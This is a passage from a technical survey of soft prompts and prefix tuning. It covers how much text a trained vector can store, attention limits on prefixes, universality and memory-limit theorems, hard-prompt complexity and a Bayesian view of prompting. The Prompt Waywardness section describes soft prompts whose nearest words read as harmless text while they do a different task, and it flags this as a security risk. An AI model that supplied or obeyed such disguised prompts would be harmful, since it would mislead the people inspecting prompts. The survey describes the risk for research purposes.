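| Pythia-160M | 768 | 787 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 512 | 288 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

By this comparison, the Llama models reached 27% and 41% of the bound for books. Even these shares overstate how much the vector specified, because the bound counts every token as a choice among 128,256 equally likely ones. A model that can count needs hardly any information to write "1, 2, 3" and so on, so such a text could be longer than the bound. Random words give a fairer comparison, at 16% and 21%. These shares are still slightly too high, since a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens and the later ones are easier to guess.

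Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention, so attention is not necessary for this kind of storage.

The vector doesn't save disk space either. For Llama-3.1-8B it takes up 8,192 bytes, and the text it reproduces takes up only about 80% as much. Ordinary compression programs shrink such texts to about half their size. Kuratov and colleagues' compression factor of 1,568 refers to the number of input positions.

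Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, slightly fewer than the 512 that a single vector held. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors in Llama-3.1-8B could hold all of *The Hobbit*, but they did not test this.

### One wrong token at the start

These capacities come from a test called teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. When the model generates text by itself, an error stays in the text and can make all the later tokens wrong too. An accuracy of 99% also allows up to 15 errors in 1,568 tokens.

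*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) tested what happens without these corrections. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing but only 0.4% when it wrote freely. The errors under teacher forcing were mostly on the first two tokens. Errors on two tokens add little to a loss summed over more than a thousand, which may be why training didn't remove them.

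In another set of runs, with texts of 1,568 tokens, accuracy was 99.96% under teacher forcing and averaged 40% in free writing. The standard deviation was 49 points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so the model must have reproduced most texts either almost completely or hardly at all.

Tarasov and colleagues trained the vector in stages. They began with the first token and trained until the model reproduced it, then added the next token and continued from the same vector. They stopped when they could not add another token within a fixed number of training steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting vectors encoded an average of 1,438 tokens, all of which the model reproduced correctly when generating freely. The 2025 result holds up fairly well under this much stricter test, although the new method takes about twice as long.

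The measured capacity also depends heavily on the search. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 160 tokens of book text in the earlier experiments and 430 in these, even though the network was the same and the criterion was stricter. Tarasov and colleagues then changed the search by writing the vector as $e = Wz + b$ and training the short vector $z$ along with $W$ and $b$. This raised the average for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, from 335 tokens to 957, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B to 1,697. These capacities are best read as what a particular search has found so far. Kuratov and colleagues suggested that newer models use their vectors better because of better training, but some of the difference may come from how easy it is to find good vectors for each model.

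How much text a vector can specify also depends on the rest of the network, which has to turn the vector back into text. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and repaired them with a little further training. Qwen3-8B could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. However, SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and 335 with all 24, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that capacity always rises with depth.

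### Writing the whole text in one pass

In these experiments, the model predicts each token after reading the tokens it has already written. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed this feedback in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They trained two vectors, $e$ and $m$, and gave the frozen model one copy of $e$ followed by $N-1$ copies of $m$. The model had to predict all $N$ tokens at once, one at each position.

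Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 724 tokens of ordinary text and 512 tokens of random words this way, again with a 99% accuracy threshold. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 362 and 256. Reproducing a text was on average 279 times as fast as generating it token by token, not counting the time to train the vectors.

When a single vector was repeated, accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 100% for one token to 45% for two, 17% for four and 1% for 256. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one of the two vectors may serve as an attention sink, a position that attracts attention without contributing much information.

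The attention formula gives a simpler reason why one vector fails. In Llama models, a token's position affects only its queries and keys. If every position contains the same vector, all the values $v_j$ are the same, and their weighted average equals that value whatever the weights. Every position then has the same activation in every layer, so the model must predict the same token everywhere and can get at most one token right in a text of two different tokens. A different vector at the start allows activations to differ between positions, because the share of attention that goes to $e$ can change as the number of copies of $m$ grows.

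This is consistent with the result that one vector can hold 1,568 tokens. In that experiment, the model receives a different token at each later position, so the positions can be distinguished by their inputs.

The vector $m$ doesn't have to contain anything about the particular text. When 256 texts shared the same $m$ and each had its own $e$, the best of ten runs still reproduced almost every token. But training became less reliable, and an average run got 83% right.

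When both methods used two vectors, writing token by token typically recovered about twice as much information from ordinary texts as writing in one pass, but nearly the same amount from random words. We would expect this if the model benefits from reading its own output mainly when the text is predictable.

### Exact probabilities are harder than exact words

To reproduce a text, the model only needs to rank the right token first at each step. Making it give every token a chosen probability is much harder. The last layer of Llama-3.2-1B turns 2,048 numbers into scores for 128,256 tokens, so the scores can vary in at most 2,048 independent directions. Most probability distributions over those tokens therefore can't be produced by any input, hard or soft.

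Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested which distributions soft prompts can produce. They chose a target distribution $p$ and trained a prompt to bring the model's distribution $q$ as close to it as possible, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

How hard a target distribution was to approximate depended on its entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Targets near either extreme were easy to approximate, and those in between were the hardest. This was true of all four models tested, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so it doesn't come from training.

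Targets of moderate entropy were easier to match when a few tokens had much more probability than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model, even a different one, were also easier to match. Wang and colleagues generally got closer to their targets with soft prompts than with hard ones, but they could not match some targets with either.

### The space around a solution

Many different vectors can make a model write the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for each of a set of 64-token texts, from different random starting points. Two vectors for the same text almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Tarasov and colleagues found that even vectors trained from the same starting point could be nearly perpendicular if the learning rates differed.

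One can test whether two solutions belong to the same region by trying the vectors between them. Kuratov and colleagues did this along straight lines between pairs of solutions, and the model made mistakes somewhere on every line they examined.

Mezentsev and Oseledets found the same with their method, but they also looked for curved paths. They connected two solutions $p_1$ and $p_2$ by a curve

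$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2p_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\pi + t^2p_2, \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and trained the point $\pi$, which determines how the curve bends, to keep the text correct along the whole path. They succeeded, which means that the solutions are connected but the region they form isn't convex. A horseshoe has the same property: one can walk from one end to the other without leaving it, but not in a straight line.

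They describe the paths as nearly straight because none was more than 1.2 times as long as the direct line. That description is somewhat misleading, because a symmetrical curve of this kind and length bulges by about 30% of the direct line's length. They also tested curves only with their own two-vector method, so it is uncertain whether the solutions that Kuratov and colleagues found are connected.

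Mezentsev and Oseledets call the regions "local" as well as connected, meaning that solutions for the same text were almost always closer to each other than to solutions for other texts. They don't mean that the regions are small, and they did not measure how far one can move from a solution before the output changes.

We can calculate this distance for the hand-built network of Petrov and colleagues. The last layer rounds each number it receives to the nearest level, and the levels are $1/V$ apart. Each number in the vector can therefore move by just under $1/(2V)$ in either direction without changing the output. With the four-word vocabulary, this limit is 0.125, so (0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.8) still gives "the film was dull". The region for one sentence of $N$ tokens takes up about $1/V^N$ of the volume of the cube where every number lies between 0 and 1, here 1/256.

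Trained models don't have such neat boundaries. Tarasov and colleagues mapped a flat slice of the input space of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, around the path their search took. The area with nearly perfect accuracy shrank as the text grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The region of exact solutions cannot grow as a text gets longer, because any vector that reproduces 200 tokens also reproduces the first 100. But the map covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, so it doesn't give the size of the whole region. The evidence suggests that the region extends far in some directions and is narrow in others.

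Different texts also don't seem to share a simple code. In SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues trained one set of 256 directions on 50 texts together, and combinations of these directions could reproduce an average of 742 tokens per text. When they kept the directions fixed and tried 50 new texts, the average fell to 9 tokens.

### Prompts whose nearest words describe another task

A soft prompt can also lie close to the embeddings of ordinary words and do a task unrelated to their meaning. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to do one task while keeping their nearest tokens the same as those of an unrelated text. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. The unrelated texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, some of which were computer code.

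For a text of $L$ tokens with input embeddings $w_1,\dots,w_L$, they trained $L$ vectors $p_1,\dots,p_L$ to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert p_l - w_l\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps each vector close to its word, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. After training, each vector was replaced with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it, and the result was compared with the intended text. The last column gives the overlap as an F1 score, where 100 means all the words match.

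| Task | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy close to an unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though its nearest tokens exactly spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts kept close to a true description of their task lost an average of 1.6% accuracy, about the same as prompts kept close to unrelated texts.

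When a prompt didn't fully match the unrelated text, the wrong words sometimes revealed the real task. In some prompts for film reviews, for example, "terrible" replaced a word in the text. In the few examples that Khashabi and colleagues print for this task, prompts with such substitutions were slightly more accurate than those that matched completely.

The effect needs a prompt of several vectors. With only four vectors, the overlap was below 60 at the usual setting of $\gamma$, while with 14 or more it was close to 100 and accuracy barely fell. The effect was also stronger in larger models. The constraint reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest.

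Khashabi and colleagues explain this geometrically. Infinitely many vectors lie in the region closest to each token's embedding, and a deep network can turn small differences between them into large differences in output. This creates a security risk, since someone could supply a soft prompt whose nearest words look harmless but that does something else. These experiments used GPT-2 models, which are now old, but the geometric argument applies to any model with a finite vocabulary and continuous input vectors.

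### Reproducing a text and doing a task

The news prompt had to work on articles that were not in its training data, whereas a vector trained to reproduce a text only has to produce that one text. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether such vectors also give the model a usable version of the text. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, they trained a vector to reproduce the question's text and put the vector in front of that text. The model still had the original text, so ideally the vector would have made no difference.

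In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. Guessing would give 25%. These figures include only vectors that reproduced the text perfectly, so faulty copies can't explain the drop.

The damage was worse on MMLU when the model had to write its answer. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and the outputs contained no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm, as in Chen's experiments, so the training must have caused the damage. The vector was trained only to make the model recite, so it may have kept the model from doing anything else.

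To find where the harm arose, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in some layers but not others. Blocking attention in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Blocking it only in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. The early layers seem to use the vector in a way that enables recitation and interferes with normal reading.

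A soft prompt for a task can't store the task's answers the way these vectors store a text. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take at most $2^{32{,}768}$ values, so it could specify arbitrary yes-or-no labels for at most 32,768 film reviews. But a soft prompt for judging reviews works on any number of them, including reviews written after the prompt was trained. Most of what the model needs to label the reviews must therefore come from its frozen weights.

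## What a prefix can and cannot change in attention

If most of what a model needs for a task is already in its frozen weights, a prompt has to bring it out, and the prompt can influence the text after it only through attention. Petrov and colleagues showed that in any one attention head, a prefix takes some attention away from the text and adds a vector of its own, but the remaining attention is divided among the text's tokens in the same proportions as before.

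### One extra term in the denominator

Suppose "movie" in the film sentence attends only to "enjoy", "'t" and "the". If the exponentials of the three scores are 6, 3 and 1, the softmax divides each by their sum, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A one-position prefix adds a fourth exponential to the sum. If it is 10, the sum doubles and the original three weights halve.

| Position | Exponential of the score | Weight without the prefix | Weight with the prefix |
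|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 10 | – | 0.50 |
| "enjoy" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| "'t" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "the" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Enjoy" still gets twice as much attention as "'t", and no prefix can change this ratio. In general, let $k_0$ and $v_0$ be the prefix's key and value, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to the prefix:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt m)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt m)+\sum_{r=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt m)}.$$

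The prefix leaves the numerators of the other weights unchanged and only increases their common denominator. Each old weight $A_{ij}$ therefore becomes $(1-\alpha_i)A_{ij}$, and the head's output $t_i$ becomes

$$t_i' = \alpha_i v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i .$$

In the example, $\alpha_i$ is 0.5, so the new output is half the old output plus half the prefix's value vector. If the old output is (0.7, 0.4) and the prefix's value vector is (−1, 2), the new output is (−0.15, 1.2).

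The prefix changes the attention output by $\alpha_i(v_0-t_i)$, which points from the old output $t_i$ towards $v_0$, so the direction of the change depends on $t_i$. Its size also depends on the text, because $\alpha_i$ does. Petrov and colleagues describe the prefix's effect as a bias in a constant direction, which is true of the added term $\alpha_i v_0$ but not of the net change. Fine-tuning isn't limited to changes of this form, since it can change the queries and keys themselves.

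Petrov and colleagues checked both equations on one head in the first layer of LLaMA, using a one-position prefix and one input sentence. After rescaling, the attention among the sentence's tokens was the same with and without the prefix, and the head's output matched the prediction.

A longer prefix has several value vectors, and each position in the text can mix them in different proportions. With ten prefix positions, the added vector can vary within a space of up to ten dimensions. But a prefix that Petrov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 to classify emotions used little of this range. In the first layer, the last input token divided its attention among the ten positions in almost the same way for every text, so the prefix acted much like a single constant vector. In the third layer, the attention to three of the positions varied considerably between texts. Petrov and colleagues suspect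 that two demands conflict in training, because the same learned vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a useful value.

For hard and soft prompts, the result compares attention before and after prompting only in the first layer, because from the second layer onwards the prompt has already changed the text's activations. The result also doesn't cover words or soft prompts placed after the text, because their activations in deeper layers depend on the text. Whether a prompt can do more in that position is an open question.

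### The effect on the next layer

A constant shift in one layer can change which words attend to which in the next. Petrov and colleagues show this for two attention layers with nothing between them. The second layer scores a pair of positions by $t_i^{\top}Ht_j$, where $H$ combines its query and key matrices. If the first layer's prefix takes the same share $\alpha$ everywhere, the new score is

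$$(1-\alpha)^2\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v_0^{\top}Ht_j+c_i .$$

The last term, $c_i$, is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it. The middle term is new and raises or lowers the score of each position $j$ according to that position's content.

Suppose that $H$ is the identity matrix and the querying position holds (2, 1). It can attend to two positions, which hold (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are 2 and 1, so they get 73% and 27% of the attention. A prefix with value (0, 4) that takes half the attention in the first layer changes the three vectors to (1, 2.5), (0.5, 2) and (0, 2.5). The scores are now 5.5 and 6.25, so the second position gets 68%.

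A prefix can therefore reverse which of two positions gets more attention one layer later. But in this formula, position $j$ gets the same bonus whichever position is attending to it. Attending to earlier copies of the current number would require a score that depends on both positions, and only the first term does. The prefix can shrink that term but can't change $H$, whereas fine-tuning can. Real networks have MLPs between their attention layers, which complicate the effect, so the formula doesn't prove that a deep network has the same limitation.

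### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 7. The model read a list and wrote another one, which counted as correct only if the whole list was right. This table illustrates the tasks with a shorter list.

| Task | Output for 3, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|
| Sort upwards | 0, 0, 1, 3 |
| Sort downwards | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Add 1 | 4, 1, 1, 2 |
| Add 2 | 5, 2, 2, 3 |
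| Sort upwards, then add 1 | 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Count how often each number occurs | 1, 2, 2, 1 |

The first model had one layer with one head and learned only to sort numbers in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0% on that task. When the original model writes its first number, the head attends most to the smallest numbers in the input. Fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but a prefix could only weaken it. The model also had no second attention layer where the shift could have changed the order.

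Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model, this time with four heads, on four tasks in equal proportions. The inputs did not indicate which task to do, so the model could only guess. The researchers then trained a one-position prefix for each task.

| Prefix trained for | Sort upwards | Sort downwards | Add 1 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 25% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| Sort upwards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
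| Sort downwards | 0% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Add 1 | 0% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Add 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

Here the heads already had the necessary attention patterns. One attended to large numbers first, one attended to small numbers first, and two attended to the list in order.

The remaining experiments tested tasks that the models had not learned. The models for the first three rows were trained on the same four tasks.

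| Model | New task | Positions in the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix | Accuracy with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 layers | sort upwards, then add 1 | 12 | 93% | not reported |
| 40 layers | count repeats | 12 | 1% | not reported |
| 4 layers | count repeats | 12 | 0% | 92% |
| 4 layers, trained to translate English words into German | translate the words into Spanish | 66 | 0.18% | 94.8% |

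A prefix could combine two skills the models already had, but it couldn't make them count repeats, even though a transformer with two layers and two heads can count them exactly. LoRA succeeded on the four-layer model with the same number of learned parameters, so the size of the prefix was not the obstacle.

LoRA changed only the MLPs in that experiment, so the query and key matrices stayed the same. This complicates the explanation that a new task needs new attention matrices. Unlike a prefix, LoRA can change how an MLP transforms each position's vector based on that vector's contents, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from the result.

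The translation test used 4,921 English words and measured only whether the model memorised the pairs. With a prefix, the model translated about ten words correctly, including "solar" and "orbital", which are the same in both languages. A prefix apparently could not store thousands of word pairs in this small network, but LoRA could by changing the weights, with half as many training steps and slightly fewer parameters than the prefix.

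### The prefix as a task selector

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention block in the four-task model works on all four answers at once and puts them in different parts of the residual stream. In their account, the MLP then selects one, and the prefix's constant vector influences which. This would explain how a vector that carries no information about the list can still determine what the model does with the list. The pixel frames worked in a similar way, by pushing hidden units across their thresholds.

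The evidence comes from the attention block's output at the last input position, just before the model writes its first number. Without a prefix, this output didn't show which task the model was about to do. With a prefix, the outputs for ten lists formed a separate cluster for each task.

These clusters are weaker evidence than they appear, because adding a different constant to each group of outputs will separate the groups whatever the MLP does next. The accuracies show that each prefix selects a task, but not that the network computes all four answers before the selection. Showing that would require reading the unused answers from the activations, or switching the task by changing only the supposed selection directions.

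### Universal approximation with chosen weights

Several proofs show that prompts can make a frozen transformer compute almost any function. Most of them choose the weights for this purpose, so they prove only that some transformer can be prompted to compute any function in a large class, which is compatible with these failures in other transformers. Petrov and colleagues instead study what prefixes can do in a transformer whose weights are already given.

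*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves one such theorem for functions with a limit on how fast their outputs can change. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. If the input and output are each a single number with four possible levels, there are $4^4=256$ functions. The prompt encodes which function to compute, and the weights contain the instructions for computing it. If the input and output each have two numbers with ten possible levels, there are $100^{100}$ functions, so the network needed for an accurate approximation can become enormous.

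In a 2024 follow-up, Petrov and colleagues proved that a suitably built transformer becomes a universal approximator with the right prefix. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for any continuous function, and the required depth grows in proportion to input length. This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' earlier result because the prefix never has to change how the text attends to itself. The built-in attention patterns already suit every function, as in the lookup table that fits in a single vector. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also uses a transformer built for the proof, and shortens the required prompt by replacing the first layer's activation function with a special one.

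The constructions can be very far from practical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one of them would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to store two input–output pairs with vectors of 768 numbers.

Chosen weights are not always necessary. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate a broad class of continuous functions. The idea follows from the attention formula. With many prompt positions, the added vector is

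$$\sum_j w_j(q)\,v_j ,$$

where the weights $w_j(q)$ depend on the query $q$. If each key marks a sample point and each value gives the function's value there, attention averages the known values and gives the most weight to the nearest points. Statisticians call this method the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Hsu and Lai construct soft prompts that make the random layer behave like it. The cost is a trade-off between the number of prompt vectors, their size and the width of the network.

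With enough positions, the prefix's "constant" vector can become almost any function of the query, but it still depends only on the query. If two texts produce the same query, the prefix supplies the same mixture of values for both.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues used this restriction to construct a task that no prompt, of any length, can make a frozen network perform. Their network has one layer, one head and given weights that satisfy some mild conditions. The task has two inputs, each two tokens long, with the same second token. The network must give a different output at that token depending on which token came first.

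At the shared token, the head's output without a prompt is $a_1$ for one input and $a_2$ for the other. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the outputs it would need for the two correct answers, and let $p$ be the average value vector of the prompt, weighted by attention. The query is the same in both cases, so $p$ is too. Only the share $\lambda_i$ of attention that stays on the text can differ:

$$\lambda_1a_1+(1-\lambda_1)p=b_1,\qquad \lambda_2a_2+(1-\lambda_2)p=b_2 .$$

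Now suppose that the four vectors point along four different axes:

$$b_1=(1,0,0,0),\quad b_2=(0,1,0,0),\quad a_1=(0,0,1,0),\quad a_2=(0,0,0,1).$$

The first equation requires $p$ to have a positive first number, a negative third number and zeros elsewhere. The second requires the first and third numbers to be zero, so no vector can satisfy both, however many prompt positions contribute to it.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this in a network with random weights and vectors of ten numbers. Once the prompt reached a certain length, adding more vectors stopped reducing the error, while fine-tuning the MLP or applying LoRA to it brought the error almost to zero. Meyer and colleagues later extended the theorem to layers with several heads and to approximate answers. A second attention layer might remove the obstacle, but Wang and colleagues leave the case of several layers open.

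They also compared the number of parameters each method needs. For some sets of $n$ examples, a one-layer transformer needs at least $n$ prompt vectors to memorise them, which is $nd$ parameters if each vector has $d$ numbers. LoRA can memorise $n$ examples with a number of parameters that also grows in proportion to $nd$. The first figure is a minimum and the second is a sufficient amount, so LoRA may need fewer parameters, but these results don't prove that it does.

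Wang and colleagues' result for deeper networks holds only under strict conditions. If no layer's attention block or MLP can magnify differences between its inputs, the whole network gives different outputs for different inputs, so a prompt can't teach it a task that requires exactly the same output for two inputs. Large prompt vectors can break these conditions, and the soft prompts they trained on LLaMA-7B grew in magnitude until the loss stopped falling.

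### How many answers a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to transformers of any depth and with any weights, trained or not. They consider $k$ inputs of $m$ tokens each and ask what share of all possible lists of outputs some soft prompt can produce, to within an error $\varepsilon$. Small changes to a prompt cause only limited changes in the output, so prompts of a given length and size can produce only a limited number of clearly different lists. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with $k$. The share that $m_p$ prompt vectors can reach is therefore at most

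$$\left[\frac{(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{m_p}}{(r/3\varepsilon)^{mk}}\right]^d ,$$

where $r$ is the largest allowed size of a vector, $d$ is how many numbers it has, and $L$ limits how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input.

For example, with $r=30$, $\varepsilon=1$, $m=1$ and $L=10^{10}$, the fraction falls below one at about 12 input–output pairs per prompt vector. With 100 vectors, the reachable share shrinks rapidly beyond about 1,200 pairs. So the number of arbitrary pairs that a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. This is consistent with the nearly proportional growth that Kuratov and colleagues measured for texts stored in several vectors.

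This limit is compatible with the universality theorems, because they fix the function class and the accuracy, then allow the network or the prompt to be as large as necessary. Meyer and colleagues keep the network fixed and count what prompts of a given length can make it do. The limit also applies to arbitrary answers, not to those that the model's weights mostly supply.

A second theorem caps the number of pairs, however long the prompt is. Attention averages over positions, so a very long prompt acts like a distribution of vectors, and only a limited number of distributions can be told apart. Meyer and colleagues present this as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts, but the cap seems much too high to explain that. With vectors of 768 numbers, $r=30$ and $L$ as low as 1, their formula allows more than $10^{1300}$ pairs, and real models run into trouble long before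 this.

### Prompts made of real tokens

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made only of vocabulary tokens. They first prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. This means that no fast method works for all transformers unless every NP-complete problem has a fast method, and none is known. They prove this by translating logic puzzles into specially built transformers, so that a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The theorem doesn't show that good prompts are hard to find for a particular trained model.

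The limits on short and long prompts hold for any fixed weights. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average effect on each token of the answer becomes negligible. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer together, the question hardly affects the answer's probability. Any given answer is then almost equally likely after two questions of the same length that end in the same token.

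Under softmax, a question can't outweigh an ever-growing prompt because real tokens have a limited range of scores. Suppose all scores lie between −2 and 2, the question has ten tokens and the prompt has 10,000. Even if every question token scores 2 and every prompt token scores −2, the question gets only 5% of the attention. With a million prompt tokens, it gets 0.05%. Yu and colleagues don't say how long a prompt must be for this to matter in a particular trained model. If a model has a larger range of scores, the prompt can be much longer before this matters.

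They also prove two theorems about what hard prompts can do. If one knows all the questions and the maximum length of the answers before choosing the weights, one can build a transformer that can be directed to any set of answers by some hard prompt. If the answers can have any length, longer ones can always come after the weights are chosen, and there are sets of questions for which no transformer can do this with prompts whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers.

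When a prompt is chosen by its performance on a sample of examples, the number of examples needed to guarantee similar performance on new ones grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula requires about 176,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rates on the sample and on new examples differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is a worst-case guarantee over every possible prompt of that length, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

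### Prompts as evidence about the task

The theorems about given weights don't use the fact that training produced those weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. A network trained to predict sequences from many tasks doesn't know which task produced the sequence in front of it. Its best strategy is to weigh each task $\tau$ by how well it explains the tokens so far:

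$$P(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau .$$

On this account, a prompt is evidence about the task. The words "Translate into German:" make translation much more probable, and the prediction changes accordingly.

Genewein and colleagues tested the idea on coin flips, where they could calculate the best prediction exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins whose biases were drawn uniformly at random. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

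Suppose the target task is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of six flips with one head, the ideal predictor estimates a 25% chance of heads, and another head raises the estimate to 33%. After a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads, the estimate is 20.6%, and another head raises it only to 21.4%. If the target is a single task from the training distribution, a long enough hard prompt can therefore make the ideal predictor behave almost perfectly.

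A prompt of coin flips can't make the trained predictor match a mixture of two coins. Suppose that the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. The best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is 68% after one head and 80% after ten heads in a row. Without a prompt, the trained predictor gives 67% and 92%. Adding two heads and two tails as a prompt lowers the second figure to 81%, but it also lowers the first to 57%. Adding more flips concentrates the predictor's probability on one range of biases, but can't split it between two separate values.

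In the experiments, a soft prompt of six vectors brought both a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one token at a time) to optimal performance on the single coin. It did better than any prompt made of six real flips. Soft prompts also improved predictions on the two-coin mixture but could not make them optimal. Changing the weights could.

The Bayesian account doesn't explain why soft prompts also turned untrained transformers into good predictors, since an untrained network has no knowledge of tasks for a prompt to select from. Genewein and colleagues attribute this result to learned vectors that put the network into states no real tokens would produce.

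The sorting experiments raise a similar problem. The Bayesian account fits two of the results well: a prefix could select one of the four training tasks, but it could not make the network count repeats, a task with no probability in the training distribution. But sorting and then adding 1 also had no probability in that distribution, and a prefix still reached 93% accuracy on it. The network must have learned separate operations that it can combine, which a mixture of four complete tasks doesn't capture.

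The results differ in who or what sets the weights.

| Result | Weights | What a prompt can or cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, universality | chosen for the proof | approximate any function with limited steepness |
| Petrov and colleagues, follow-up of 2024 | chosen for the proof | approximate any continuous function |
| Hsu and Lai | random | approximate functions of the query with one layer |
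| Petrov and colleagues, attention | any given weights | cannot change the proportions of attention within a head |
| Wang and colleagues, limits | given, one layer | cannot fit certain pairs of examples |
| Meyer and colleagues | any given weights | can store a number of pairs at most proportional to its length |
| Yu and colleagues, short and long prompts | any given weights | has little effect if very short, and drowns out the question if very long |
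| Genewein and colleagues | set by training | can select a single trained task, but not every mixture |

### From toy models to large ones

The attention equations hold for both small and large models, but the conclusion that prefixes can't teach new tasks is based on the toy experiments. Petrov and colleagues do not settle how far that conclusion applies to large pretrained models.

Some of Petrov and colleagues' own results don't fit the idea that a prefix can only select and combine known skills. Prefixes of 100 positions reached about 50% on a task that involves counting, replacing every number that occurs fewer than $N$ times with zero, in models with 16 and 32 layers, although neither model had learned to count. With a 50-position prefix, the 32-layer model failed on three tasks that it had learned in its original training. Those failures must have come from training the prefix, although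 Petrov and colleagues suggest that a failed prefix probably means the model lacks a necessary skill.

It is also hard to say what counts as a new skill for a model trained on much of the internet. Petrov and colleagues predict that a prompt will probably not teach a model to translate into a language it has never seen, even with many example translations. But a model that has learned to look up words in a dictionary and apply grammar rules could use those skills on an unfamiliar language. Petrov and colleagues allow for this kind of success when a task is algorithmic, because a prompt can then supply new data to a procedure the model already knows.

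The attention result also describes a single pass over a fixed text. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each new token becomes a position with its own key and value, and later tokens can attend to it. For example, if a prompt makes a model write down a running count, later tokens can attend to that count, which the original list did not contain. The toy models had learned to write only the final list, so their failure at counting doesn't show whether a model that can write intermediate steps would also fail.

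## How an instruction takes effect from layer to layer

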